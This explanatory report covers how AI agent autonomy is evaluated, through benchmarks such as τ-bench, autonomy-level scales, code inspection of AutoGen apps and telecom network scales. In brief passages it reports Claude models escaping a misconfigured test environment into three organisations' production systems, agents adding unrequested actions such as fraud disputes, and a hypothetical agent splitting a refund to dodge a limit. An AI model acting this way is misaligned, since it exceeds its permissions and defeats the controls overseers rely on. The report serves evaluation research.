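# Evaluating the autonomy of AI agents in simulation, testbeds and production

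## What is being evaluated, and in which settings?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running code, changing a database record or sending a message. Evaluating an agent's autonomy means finding out how far it operates without human involvement. Developers want to know this before they release an agent, and companies want to know it before they give one access to their customers' accounts. The evidence comes from three settings. In simulations, a program or model imitates some of the agent's users, tools or surroundings. In testbeds, the agent works on real software or equipment that engineers keep separate from ordinary operations. In production, the agent operates live, with real users and real consequences.

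Most of the published numbers come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether the agent succeeded. Benchmark scores shape decisions about release, funding and deployment. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind such decisions, which goes from the score to what the agent can do, and from there to whether it will be useful and safe at work. Either step can be wrong, and the errors are easier to find once the system being tested is separated into its parts.

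### The agent and the software around it

Researchers have no standard definition of "agent". Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic that stresses a language model's control over its own process and use of tools. Requiring independence by definition makes it harder to measure, because the definition would exclude a system that stopped for approval at every step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a less restrictive definition, an AI system with tools that let it act, and leaves the degree of autonomy open.

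Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as a typical job for an agent, because the decision depends on context and exceptions that fixed rules handle badly. The shop's agent consists of a language model, written instructions containing the refund policy, and four tools for looking up an order, verifying the customer's identity, issuing a refund of up to $100, and sending a confirmation.

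A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The software around the model sends the model this message, the instructions and a list of the tools. The model outputs a tool call (one use of a tool), in this case a request for the order record. The software executes the call and returns the result to the model. This process repeats until the model replies without calling a tool or reaches a step limit.

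Engineers call this surrounding software the scaffold or agent harness. A separate program, the evaluation harness, runs the tests, records each step and applies the grader, which is the program, model or person that decides whether the result counts as a success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" always tests the model and the agent harness together. If the shop changes either, the old score no longer applies to the combination it is running. The same guide distinguishes the outcome from the agent's closing message, so "your refund is on its way" counts as a success only if the payment system shows a refund.

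### Capability, autonomy and integration

Capability is what an agent can accomplish without restrictions, and evaluators usually measure it as the success rate on a set of tasks. Autonomy is the extent to which the agent operates without human involvement. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy independently of its capability. The refund agent might be able to settle 99 in 100 requests correctly, but its autonomy is low if a clerk has to confirm every tool call. A much weaker agent can run unattended all night if its only job is to acknowledge requests and sort them into folders. Their scale therefore ranks agents by the role left to the user, from operator down to observer.

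Writers on governance also distinguish what a system can do from what it is permitted to do. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, treats capability as a property of the system and permission as a relation between the system and the place where it works. Being able to administer medication, for example, does not authorize a robot to do so in a clinic. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) rates an assistant for energy operations as a "Junior Operator" on capability because it writes and runs its own database queries, but a human still makes the decision.

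Capability and autonomy are easier to separate in concept than in data. An agent that often gets stuck will hand over more cases to humans, so poor capability looks like low autonomy even when nobody meant to restrict the agent. A low rate of human involvement may reflect a good agent or an easy workload.

Integration is how an agent is connected to a live platform, including its data, permissions, tools and place in the workflow. Feng and colleagues use the related term "agency". In their example, an agent that can call only a calculator, but does so all day without supervision, has little agency and a great deal of autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) also puts the two on separate axes, with agency as what a system can perceive and affect. For the refund agent, a mistake costs far more if approved refunds go straight to the customer's bank than if they enter a queue that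 an accountant releases each evening, even though the model and its success rate are the same. OpenAI's guide suggests rating every tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it can write data, whether its effects are reversible, which account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake.

### Designed, permitted and exercised autonomy

The question "How autonomous is the refund agent?" is still ambiguous. It can be about the agent's design. For example, if the harness halts at any refund above $100 until a person approves it, an inspector can find that requirement in the code. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring autonomy this way, from the orchestration code (the code that runs the agent), without running the agent.

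The operator, here the shop, may permit the agent to do less than its design allows. For example, the shop might send every refund above $20 to a clerk for the first month. OpenAI advises human oversight of large refunds until confidence in the agent's reliability grows. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates that cap the level of autonomy at which an agent may operate.

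Exercised autonomy is how independently the agent acts in use. The agent may pass cases to the clerk that it had permission to settle. The clerk may approve forty refunds in a minute without opening one, in which case human approval is little more than a formality. Anthropic describes autonomy in practice as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product", and its usage data suggest that people grant agents less latitude than the models could handle. Exercised autonomy can also exceed what the operator meant to permit. For example, an agent that splits a $180 refund into two payments of $90 keeps each tool call within the limit but defeats the limit's purpose.

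### What is real in each setting

The settings differ in which parts of the refund agent's world are real.

| | Simulation | Testbed | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | A language model plays the customer | Staff or scripts send requests | Customers |
| Tools | Imitations that return plausible results | The shop's own software, in a separate copy | The live software |
| Data | Invented orders | Invented or copied orders | Current orders and accounts |
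| Consequences | None outside the program | Confined to the copy | Money moves |

τ-Bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra, is a simulation of this kind. A language model plays the customer (a "simulated user"), and the agent has to hold a conversation, query a made-up database and follow a policy document. OSWorld is closer to a testbed: its 369 tasks run in ordinary desktop and web applications, and scripts afterwards inspect the files, settings and databases that the agent has changed.

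Plenty of tests straddle the columns, for instance by letting a simulated customer loose on a real copy of the shop's software. It is therefore more informative to state which of the four rows are real than to argue over the label. Three mixed forms recur:

- In a replay, evaluators start a new model or agent from recorded production situations and keep its actions away from live systems.
- In shadow running, the agent receives live requests but has no power to act on them.
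- In a limited pilot, a small group of real users gets the agent before a gradual wider release.

The word "separate" in the testbed column is an assumption that engineers have to check. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) discusses a review of 141,006 evaluation runs that Anthropic published in July 2026. In three of those runs, Claude models got out through a misconfigured partner environment and entered the production systems of three organisations. Their prompts had stated that they had no internet access. In the shop example, the equivalent would be a test copy that someone had set up with the live payment key.

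### Three kinds of validity

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the ways a test result can mislead, using terms from measurement theory that it takes from the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell. Most of these terms apply to tests of agents as well as to trials with people.

Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. If the shop sends its agent 200 simulated requests and counts the correct refunds, it has measured capability. The count gives no information about autonomy unless someone also records how often a human had to approve, correct or take over. This is why Feng and colleagues consider capability benchmarks alone uninformative about autonomy. The criteria in a scoring rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) include a precise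 definition of the target and a design that distinguishes it from similar properties, which for autonomy mainly means capability.

Even "success" may cover several things. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) separates whether the agent handled the task, whether it respected the policy and whether it made the right decision about committing to an action. An agent that refunds the right customer without verifying identity has handled the task but violated the policy. Production data have the same difficulty. Anthropic tracks how long its coding agent works before it stops, but acknowledges that this is an imperfect proxy for autonomy because a more capable model may finish the same work sooner.

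In a randomised trial, internal validity means that the difference between two groups comes from the treatment. Kirgis and colleagues adapt the term to agent benchmarks, which are internally valid when high scorers are capable and low scorers are not. They examined runs from 13 models on the airline version of τ-Bench and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. Nine tasks contradicted the policy given to the agent, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight contained database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average score, which counts only tasks that an agent passes on all five attempts, from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that agents averaged under 2% on the removed tasks. The search began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and removing such tasks raises the average whether they are faulty or just hard, so the evidence that they were faulty is the manual check that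 followed, not the higher average.

Scores can be too high, too. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks. This could happen when the policy forbids a refund, because the correct outcome is then an unchanged database. Anthropic's guide to evaluation gives an example of a score that was too low. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The score reached 95% after repairs, but Anthropic also switched to a less restrictive scaffold, so the grading errors do not account for the whole rise.

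Agreement between graders does not fix any of these problems. Caban observes that a panel of graders can agree perfectly about conversations that a poor simulated user has already distorted.

External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other users, tasks and settings. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users volunteered more information at the start and pushed back less when the conversation went wrong. A refund agent that does well with these simulated users may not do as well with real customers.

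Kirgis and colleagues looked at the opposite kind of customer, one who keeps pressing for an exception. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had about the same benchmark score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. A shop couldn't have predicted this difference from the scores alone. The comparison covers only 13 tasks, so the factor of four is rough.

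### Why no setting is enough

Krentsel and colleagues describe choosing a setting as trading fidelity, or closeness to the real world, against coverage and cost. In a simulation, the shop can send the broken-kettle request a thousand times and vary only the customer's tone. If the refund rate changes, the cause is known, and no customer has lost money. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which presents a framework for generating simulated safety tests, claims this advantage of control and clear attribution but acknowledges that its environments cannot fully reproduce the ambiguity and unreliable tools of real deployments.

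Production exposes an agent to ambiguity and failing tools, but only in the cases that arise. An agent may process thousands of refunds below $100 without producing any evidence about how it would handle its first four-figure refund, which Krentsel and colleagues would have it escalate to a human. Live traffic also doesn't include the correct answers, so somebody must work out afterwards which refunds were right. Customers bear the consequences of the agent's failures. Some conditions, such as a large outage or a security breach, are too dangerous or expensive to stage on a live system.

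A testbed catches faults that a simulation would miss, such as a payment screen that times out halfway through. But it costs more to build than a simulation, has no real customers, and goes out of date whenever the live platform changes.

Exercised autonomy depends partly on how users and clerks behave once they have worked with the agent for a while, and Anthropic concludes that evaluations before deployment cannot fully characterise it. Production records cannot replace capability tests, because an agent that must stop for approval seldom shows what it could do alone.

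Krentsel and colleagues suggest starting with cheap, crude evaluators and ending with expensive, faithful ones, so that most bad candidates are rejected before the expensive stages. The refund agent might first face simulated customers, then a copy of the shop, then a replay of last month's requests, and then a small pilot. This saves money only if an agent that passes one stage is likely to pass the next, and Krentsel and colleagues list calibrating the stages in this way as an open research problem.

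## How is an agent assigned a level of autonomy?

A level of autonomy is a step on an ordered scale that describes how an agent and a human divide work and control. Evaluators can assign a level by running the agent with a helper standing by, reading its code, reading its documentation, or going through a workflow and noting who does each task. These methods can give the same agent different levels, partly because they don't all measure the same thing.

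### Five roles for the user

The five levels of Feng and colleagues describe designed autonomy, and each divides the work differently between user and agent.

| Level and role of the user | Division of work | Observable difference from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and leads the work; the agent helps on request | (lowest level) |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan, and each does part of the work | The agent works on its own tasks in parallel; the user can edit its work or take over at any point |
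| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and consults the user on expertise and preferences | The user requests changes by message and may have no way to take over |
| 4. Approver | The agent works alone until it is blocked or reaches an action that needs approval | The agent no longer seeks opinions on its plan |
| 5. Observer | The agent plans and does everything | The user can read the logs and switch the agent off, but cannot give input |

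To show that the level is a design choice, Feng and colleagues keep the model, tools and request fixed and vary only how the work is divided between the user and the agent. In their example, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user opens a browser and the agent suggests search terms. At level 2, the user edits the agent's plan, leaves the reading to the agent and does the data analysis.

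Levels 3 and 4 are the hardest to tell apart from outside, and the best clue is what the agent asks the user. A level 3 agent asks what the final report should achieve, while a level 4 agent has already chosen a bulleted format and asks the user to approve it. In the online shop, a level 3 refund agent would ask a clerk whether a kettle with a dented lid counts as broken. A level 4 agent would decide that it does and ask for approval to pay the refund. A level 5 agent would pay without asking, and if something blocked the payment, it would keep trying or find another way to pay.

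Feng and colleagues also assigned autonomy levels to existing products based on their public releases and demos as of June 2025. They placed Microsoft Copilot at level 1, OpenAI's Operator at level 2, Gemini Deep Research at level 3, the coding agent Devin at level 4, and The AI Scientist, a system for automated research, at level 5.

The levels are based on both what the agent does and what the interface lets the user do. These criteria usually indicate the same level, but not always. For example, if an agent never contacts its user but the user can take over at any moment, the agent's behavior fits level 5 and the user's controls fit level 2.

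### Assisted evaluation

Feng and colleagues propose a test for assigning the level, which they call an assisted evaluation. The agent works through a set of benchmark tasks while a user stands by to help. The user may be a person or another AI agent, whose own errors would then affect the result. The evaluator first chooses a threshold T, the success rate that counts as good enough, and then proceeds in rounds:

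1. The agent attempts the tasks without help. If it reaches T, it is at level 5.
2. If it falls short, the user gives the help typical of level 4, such as approving or rejecting actions, and records it. If the agent still falls short, the next round adds the feedback typical of level 3, and so on down the scale.
3. When the agent reaches T, the evaluator reads the record of the user's involvement and assigns the level whose description fits it.

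The assigned level is the highest *k* for which *s*ₖ ≥ T, where *s*ₖ is the success rate with the help typical of level *k*.

Suppose the shop tries this with 200 old refund requests (the numbers are invented). In the first round the agent works alone and settles 72% correctly. In the second round a clerk approves or rejects each refund without comment, which stops some wrong payments and raises the success rate to 81%. In the third round the clerk also answers questions about the policy and comments on the agent's reasoning, and the success rate reaches 93%.

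| Threshold T | First round to reach it | Assigned level |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | No help (72%) | 5 |
| 80% | Approvals (81%) | 4 |
| 90% | Feedback (93%) | 3 |

The agent and the data are the same in every row. The level depends on how many errors the shop is willing to accept, so a level from an assisted evaluation means little unless the evaluator also states T.

The assigned level also depends on chance. With 200 requests, a measured rate of 81% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 76% to 86%. At T = 80%, another sample of requests could easily have put the agent at level 3. The shop would need about 6,000 requests to reduce the margin of error to one percentage point.

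The full procedure is long for an agent at level 1, which has to go through all five rounds. Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects and then reducing or adding help. This shortcut works only if more help never lowers the success rate, but they point out that users may introduce errors when the material is too complex for them. If the clerk's comments confused the agent and it did worse in the third round than in the second, an evaluator who started at level 2 and reduced help could stop at the third round and never discover that the agent does well with approvals alone.

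### Does the test measure autonomy or capability?

Assisted evaluation is meant to measure autonomy separately from capability, but the minimum help an agent needs to succeed depends on how capable it is. Suppose the shop switches to a better model that settles 91% of requests alone. At T = 90%, the agent moves from level 3 to level 5, although nobody has redesigned how it works with the clerk.

The approval rule in the shop's software makes this worse. If the software stops every refund above $100 for approval and the first round has nobody to approve them, those requests fail however good the model is. The evaluator can either count them as failures, which mixes the effects of the software's design and the model's capability in one score, or disable the rule and score an agent that the shop does not run.

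Conversely, developers may build a poor agent to run unattended, with no channel for questions or approvals. Its designed autonomy is level 5. If it resolves 40% of requests alone, then by the test's standard it needs more help, but it has no way to receive it.

Feng and colleagues describe the quantity to be measured both as the involvement that an agent requests and as the minimum involvement that it needs to pass. The two differ when an agent misjudges itself. An overconfident agent requests less help than it needs, while an overcautious one sends the clerk cases that it would have settled correctly. An evaluator could separate the two quantities by offering every kind of help from the start, counting the agent's requests, and reporting that count next to the success rate. The count would measure the autonomy that the agent exercises under test conditions.

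Even with this flaw, the original procedure measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which an ordinary benchmark does not. AI companies' safety frameworks often set their risk thresholds at the ability to complete certain tasks autonomously, such as earning money. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent that fails at this alone but succeeds after one click of approval poses a similar risk to one that needs no click. A pass-or-fail test would put the two on opposite sides of the threshold. The result of an assisted evaluation is therefore useful as a measure of capability with different amounts of help. It is weaker support for certifying that an agent will never act above a given level of autonomy, because success with little help does not show that the agent will restrain itself.

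### Reading the code

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues propose code inspection and try it on applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for AI agents. They score five attributes, of which two concern impact (what the agent could bring about) and three concern oversight.

| | Attribute | Less autonomy | Middle | More autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
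| Impact | Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Runs any code |
| Impact | Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Isolated container | Internet and the host machine |
| Oversight | Orchestration (how agents interact) | Fixed sequence | Flexible, with a set end | No set end |
| Oversight | Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about stopping | Never consults the user |
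| Oversight | Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Specific settings determine most scores. For example, AutoGen has a parameter for human input with the values "always", "terminate" and "never". Another setting controls whether the agent's code runs inside a container, which keeps the code from altering the host machine.

Three researchers scored ten applications and then agreed on a result for each. Eight of the ten could run arbitrary code, seven ran in the least restricted environment, and seven never consulted the user. All ten kept at least some logs. The applications were popular or otherwise notable open-source projects, so these proportions do not apply to commercial agents.

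The agreement between the raters' independent scores shows how far the code determines the level of autonomy. Cihon and colleagues measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.64 overall, 0.67 for orchestration and 0.65 for the human in the loop, but only 0.30 for actions. Developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, so a reviewer who looks only at AutoGen's settings may miss much of what an application can do. This is a serious weakness because an operator worried about damage most needs to know which actions are possible.

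Code inspection is cheap, safe and scales to many applications, but it measures only the autonomy an agent was designed to have, and it measures that incompletely. An AutoGen agent with human input set to "always" may still continue after a delay if its developer has configured an automatic reply. An application can also have one agent converse with the user while a dozen others work without any human input. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder still to compare an agent that requests approval after every mouse click with one that requests it only after trying several search tools. Their three-step scale doesn't establish which is more autonomous.

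An evaluator cannot tell from the code how people respond to the agent, including whether the shop's clerk opens cases before approving them. Feng and colleagues therefore treat code inspection as a first step, followed by tests in which a user and the agent interact.

### Levels for products on the market

For most commercial agents, outsiders have neither the code nor the means to run a full evaluation. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) assigned autonomy levels to 30 widely used products based on public documents and correspondence with developers. They tried some interfaces through accounts and demos but ran no experiments. At least one other member of the team reviewed each entry. They gave the companies four weeks to send corrections, and four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments.

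Nearly every entry is a range:

| Product | Levels on Feng and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|
| Chat assistants | 1 to 3 |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | 1 to 4 |
| ChatGPT Agent | 2 to 4 |
| Browser agents such as Perplexity Comet | 4 to 5 |
| Business platforms, while a customer designs an agent | 1 to 2 |
| Business platforms, once the agent is running | 3 to 5 |

Claude Code covers four levels because the user can switch modes. In plan mode it works much like a chatbot, and with automatic approval on, it takes many steps without asking. On the business platforms, the level changes between building the agent and running it. On HubSpot's Breeze, for example, a customer fills in templates and sets rules with the AI as an assistant. The finished agent can then start by itself when a database record changes and run at level 5.

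These levels measure designed autonomy, based on a product's most capable documented ready-made configuration, so they can overstate the autonomy of an agent in use. For example, Breeze requires approval for actions by default, so a customer who keeps that setting has an agent well below level 5. The index also excludes agents that could not reach level 2, so it does not show how common low-autonomy agents are.

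Some of the ranges are hard to reconcile with the definitions. At Feng and colleagues' level 5, the user's only means of involvement is an emergency off switch. Yet Staufer and colleagues place browser agents at levels 4 to 5, even though they found that several pause for approval at logins and payments. They also found no documented way to stop four of the 30 products, including Breeze, although these operate autonomously. Either Breeze has an undocumented off switch, or it lacks the one control that level 5 requires and doesn't fit the scale.

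### Networks scored task by task

Telecom companies have their own scales for the systems that run their networks, and they score individual tasks before assigning an overall level. TM Forum, an industry association, started its project on autonomous networks in 2019 and has a scale that runs from level 0 (manual operation) to level 5 (full autonomy). According to *ANI-Gamut* (2026), assessors record whether staff or the system does each of five kinds of activity: handling intent (translating what an operator or customer wants into instructions for the network), awareness, analysis, decision and execution.

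The standards body 3GPP has a similar scheme for mobile networks. According to iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, which reproduces the standard, assessors mark each category of task as "human", "human and system" or "system". A worked example in iTecSpec's *Generic classification of autonomous network level* divides network optimisation into ten tasks. At level 1, the system makes adjustments that humans have specified and collects some of the data, while humans do the other eight tasks. At level 2, the system also identifies faults and traces their causes, within limits that humans have set.

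Even these closely related scales differ slightly. TM Forum's table, which *Large-Scale AI in Telecom* (2025) reprints, still assigns analysis to staff at level 2 and shares it between staff and system from level 3. In 3GPP's example, the system already does some of the analysis at level 2.

The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, published its *Framework for evaluating intelligence levels of future networks including IMT-2020* (Recommendation Y.3173) in 2020. (IMT-2020 is the ITU's name for 5G.) The framework also divides the assessment into dimensions and applies a common method to them. Its levels grade "intelligence", a related concept that includes capability, rather than autonomy.

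The European standards institute ETSI turns such judgements into arithmetic. ETSI's *Experiential Networked Intelligence (ENI); Evaluation of categories for AI application to Networks* (2024) scores five dimensions from 0 to 5: the interface between people and machine, participation in decisions, data collection, degree of intelligence, and adaptability to the environment. For three of these, decisions, data collection and intelligence, the score depends on the share of the work that the system does:

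| Share of work done by the system | Score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| Under 50% | 1 |
| 50 to 75% | 2 |
| 75 to 90% | 3 |
| Over 90% | 4 |
| 100% | 5 |

The overall score is a weighted average, *S* = Σ *wᵢsᵢ*, where *sᵢ* is the score on a dimension and *wᵢ* is its weight. Experts set the weights directly or derive them by comparing the dimensions in pairs. For example, a hypothetical network might score 3 for its interface, 1 for decisions, 5 for data collection, 4 for intelligence and 2 for adaptability. With equal weights, the average is 3, which puts the network at level 3 even though humans still do more than half of the decision-making, because full automation of data collection offsets the low score for decisions.

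Averaging also treats the steps between scores as equal, but moving from 1 to 2 may not be as large a change as moving from 4 to 5. ETSI acknowledges that subjective factors will influence the scores, and it does not specify how to quantify changes in the environment.

ETSI then checks the level against performance. For planning network expansions, it recommends an accuracy of 90% at level 2, 92% at level 3 and 95% at level 4. If a network misses the target for its level, the assessor should regard the level as unconvincing. Feng and colleagues try to assign levels independently of capability, whereas ETSI makes capability a condition of the level. An engineer deciding how far to trust a network may well prefer ETSI's approach, but its levels cannot measure autonomy separately from capability.

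A second ETSI score comes closer to measuring permitted autonomy. It rates how much responsibility for decisions the operator has delegated to the network, separately for each phase of work, such as planning or maintenance, and for each part of the network. A score of 3 means that the network recommends decisions, 4 that it may also decide alone in off-peak hours, and 5 that it decides alone and escalates only severe unforeseen events. Responsibility is assigned by who makes the final decision, so if the network decides to expand a data centre and engineers then build the extension, the responsibility still lies with the network.

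Companies have an interest in being assigned a high level. TM Forum's *Telco industry further standardizes autonomous network assessment* describes a 2024 trial in which two dozen operators used a questionnaire to assess how they handle faults. The first results showed that the questionnaires needed refinement before scores could be compared on a common basis, so TM Forum published standardised versions. Qian Bing, a research director at China Telecom, predicted that every operator would reach level 4 by 2025 if operators assessed themselves without external review. For comparison, TM Forum's *GB1059 Autonomous Network Level Evaluation Tool (ANLET) v1.0.0* cites a survey in which about half of the responding companies rated themselves at level 1.

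### The driving levels behind the scales

The best-known scale of this kind is J3016, a standard for driving automation from the engineering association SAE International. Its six levels run from no automation to full automation. Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems* (2021) reports that SAE revised it in April 2021 with the International Organization for Standardization. At level 2, the system supports steering and acceleration while a human drives. At level 3, the system drives, with a human as the fallback. At level 4, it provides its own fallback, and at level 5 it can do so in any environment.

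TM Forum's labels, "partial", "conditional", "high" and "full", are the same as those for driving. Lassiter and Bent trace Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale for AI agents directly to J3016, the driving standard. Feng and colleagues draw instead on research into how people work with AI, so their levels describe the user's role rather than the share of the work the machine does.

Different scales can assign different numbers to the same degree of autonomy. For inclusion in their index, Staufer and colleagues required what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call intermediate autonomy. This is level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, but Staufer and colleagues equated it with level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale. Role names also differ in meaning between scales. "Consultant" is the AI's role at level 2 of a scale by Morris and colleagues, which Lassiter and Bent also describe, but it is the user's role at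 level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale.

J3016 also ties a level to conditions. A level 4 system may drive itself only in a certain area or in certain weather, and the standard calls these conditions the system's operational design domain. The refund agent's equivalent would be "level 4 for domestic orders under $100". Feng and colleagues attach no such conditions to their five roles, although the certificates they propose would name the environment in which a level applies.

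### Can one level describe an agent?

The refund agent does several jobs, and the shop may have good reasons to treat them differently. Its designed autonomy might look like this:

| Task | Level | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up an order and reporting its status | 5 | Verified customers |
| Refunding an undisputed fault | 4 | Up to $100 |
| Judging whether damage counts as a fault | 3 | All orders |
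| Refunding more than $100 | 1 | The clerk decides; the agent prepares the file |

A single number hides most of the differences between these tasks. If 60% of requests are about order status, 25% are undisputed refunds, 10% are disputed and 5% are large, the average level is about 4.4. That average doesn't match the level of any of the tasks, and it would rise if more customers asked about order status. The highest level, 5, is accurate only for a task that cannot lose the shop money. Reporting the lowest level would make the agent look like a passive assistant.

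The AutoGen results show the same difficulty in real software. GPT-Academic could run any code in an unrestricted environment but always consulted the user. Letta and Langflow could do the same and never consulted the user, but they had better monitoring. Ranking the three on one scale would require deciding how much monitoring makes up for the lack of user approval, which nobody can determine by inspecting the code.

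A single level can still be useful. A regulator or customer comparing thirty products cannot study a table for each, and a ceiling ("never above level 3") is easy to remember and check. The single level should be the agent's highest, because an average can hide a task that nobody supervises. The ceiling should apply only to tasks with serious consequences, because otherwise harmless lookups will determine the level. Anyone deciding on access needs the full list of tasks, showing each task's level, its conditions, and whether the level is designed, permitted or exercised.

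However, a list of tasks is of limited use to the person in the conversation. Staufer and colleagues observe that ChatGPT uses a single interface for tasks ranging from answering questions at level 1 to acting on websites at level 4, and that users may not anticipate which request will trigger a real action. A customer of the shop who types "the kettle is broken, what can I do?" may want advice, but the agent may treat the message as a refund request.

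## What can a simulation show about an agent, and how does it mislead?

An assisted evaluation of the refund agent takes hundreds of conversations. Few evaluators can recruit people for that, so they usually simulate the conversations. This gives them control over the test, but the simulated user and the grader are software, and their faults affect the agent's score.

### How a simulated run works

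τ-bench, which Sierra released in June 2024, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In the online shop, such a task might look like this. A written scenario, which only the simulated user receives, describes a customer who wants to return a broken kettle, wants to know how much money will come back, and remembers an email address but not the order number. The agent receives the shop's policy and tools. It has to ask for the email address, find the order and issue the refund. The tools read from and write to a small database, so if the agent looks up the order again after the refund, the record shows it.

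When the conversation ends, the grader runs the task's reference actions, a list of correct tool calls, and compares the resulting database with the one the agent left. The two must be identical, as Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lost in Simulation*. The agent's messages must also contain all the information the scenario asks for, which the grader checks by searching for fixed strings. An agent that refunds the kettle but also cancels another order fails, even if the simulated customer sounds pleased. An agent also fails if it finds an acceptable solution that the designers didn't think of.

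The current version for testing agents is τ³-bench, from March 2026. Sierra's *Hyper-τ-bench* describes a newer relative that tests whether models can build agents. τ³-bench repairs many of the old tasks and adds spoken conversations and a banking domain. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the banking domain, where the agent must search 698 documents for the relevant policies. Some tools are missing from the agent's list, and it can learn of them only by reading the right document. In an example from Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, an agent handling a disputed payment may have to find the dispute policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order.

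The best model passed about a quarter of the banking tasks at launch. By December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' independent ranking, the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, with 51.3%. Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 were less than a point behind.

### Repetition, control and harmless failure

An agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. A simulation can repeat the task under the same conditions, so evaluators can measure how consistent the agent is. τ-bench does this with pass^k, which estimates the probability that an agent passes a task on all of *k* runs. If the agent passes *c* of *n* runs, the estimate for that task is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. An agent that passes four runs out of five gets 80% for *k* = 1, 60% for *k* = 2 and 0% for *k* = 5. The benchmark then averages the estimates over all tasks.

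Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of the banking tasks on a single try and 20.6% on all four tries. If every task had the same 37.4% chance of success, the agent would pass only about 2% on all four. The successes must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks that the agent handles dependably. This helps an operator who wants to permit more autonomy for some tasks than for others.

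Simulation also lets evaluators change one condition at a time. When Sierra gave the agent the exact documents it needed, the best success rate in the banking domain rose from about 25% to only about 40%, so most of the failures had a cause other than failed search. In the voice tests, agents completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clean audio and 26% to 38% with background noise, interruptions and a poor connection. A bank couldn't isolate this effect using its own calls, because callers with bad connections may also ask for different things.

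Sierra also found that many models took the expected actions and then added others without the user's permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer had asked for a replacement card. Such an agent exercises more autonomy than the user granted. In the simulation, the only damage is a wrong entry in an invented database.

### Simulated customers and people

Seshadri and colleagues tested whether simulated users are a good substitute for people. They first ran the same GPT-4o agent on all 115 retail tasks, changing only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate varied by almost 9 percentage points, from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-4o (67.8%) and Kimi K2 Thinking (71.3%) in between. Each figure is an average of three runs, and for the two Claude models the runs had a standard deviation of over 3 points,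 so the exact size of the shift is uncertain.

Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer. The participants were in nine groups, which differed by country, age and, in the United States, dialect, and most groups had about 40 people. Each person worked through four of 18 retail tasks by chatting with the agent. To choose the 18, the researchers had run the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then taken three tasks from each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%.

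With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The simulated rates at the six levels average 50%, which is close because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. On the hardest tasks, the agent always failed with the simulated customer but succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with people. On moderate tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer and 39.0% with people. Seshadri and colleagues summarise the errors as Σ *wᵢ* |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|, where *hᵢ* and *sᵢ* are the success rates with human and simulated users at level *i*, and *wᵢ* is that level's share of the human conversations. The result was 15.1 percentage points.

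The design explains part of the error on hard tasks. A rate of 0% can only go up, and some tasks probably scored 0% through bad luck in five runs. This doesn't explain the drop on moderate tasks, where luck could have pushed the simulated rate either way. But each difficulty level contains only three tasks, so one unusual task could account for much of a gap.

The average also hides differences between groups. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with white Americans who speak Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. The simulated user was also less accurate for the second group, with an error of 20.3 points compared with 11.7 for the first. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

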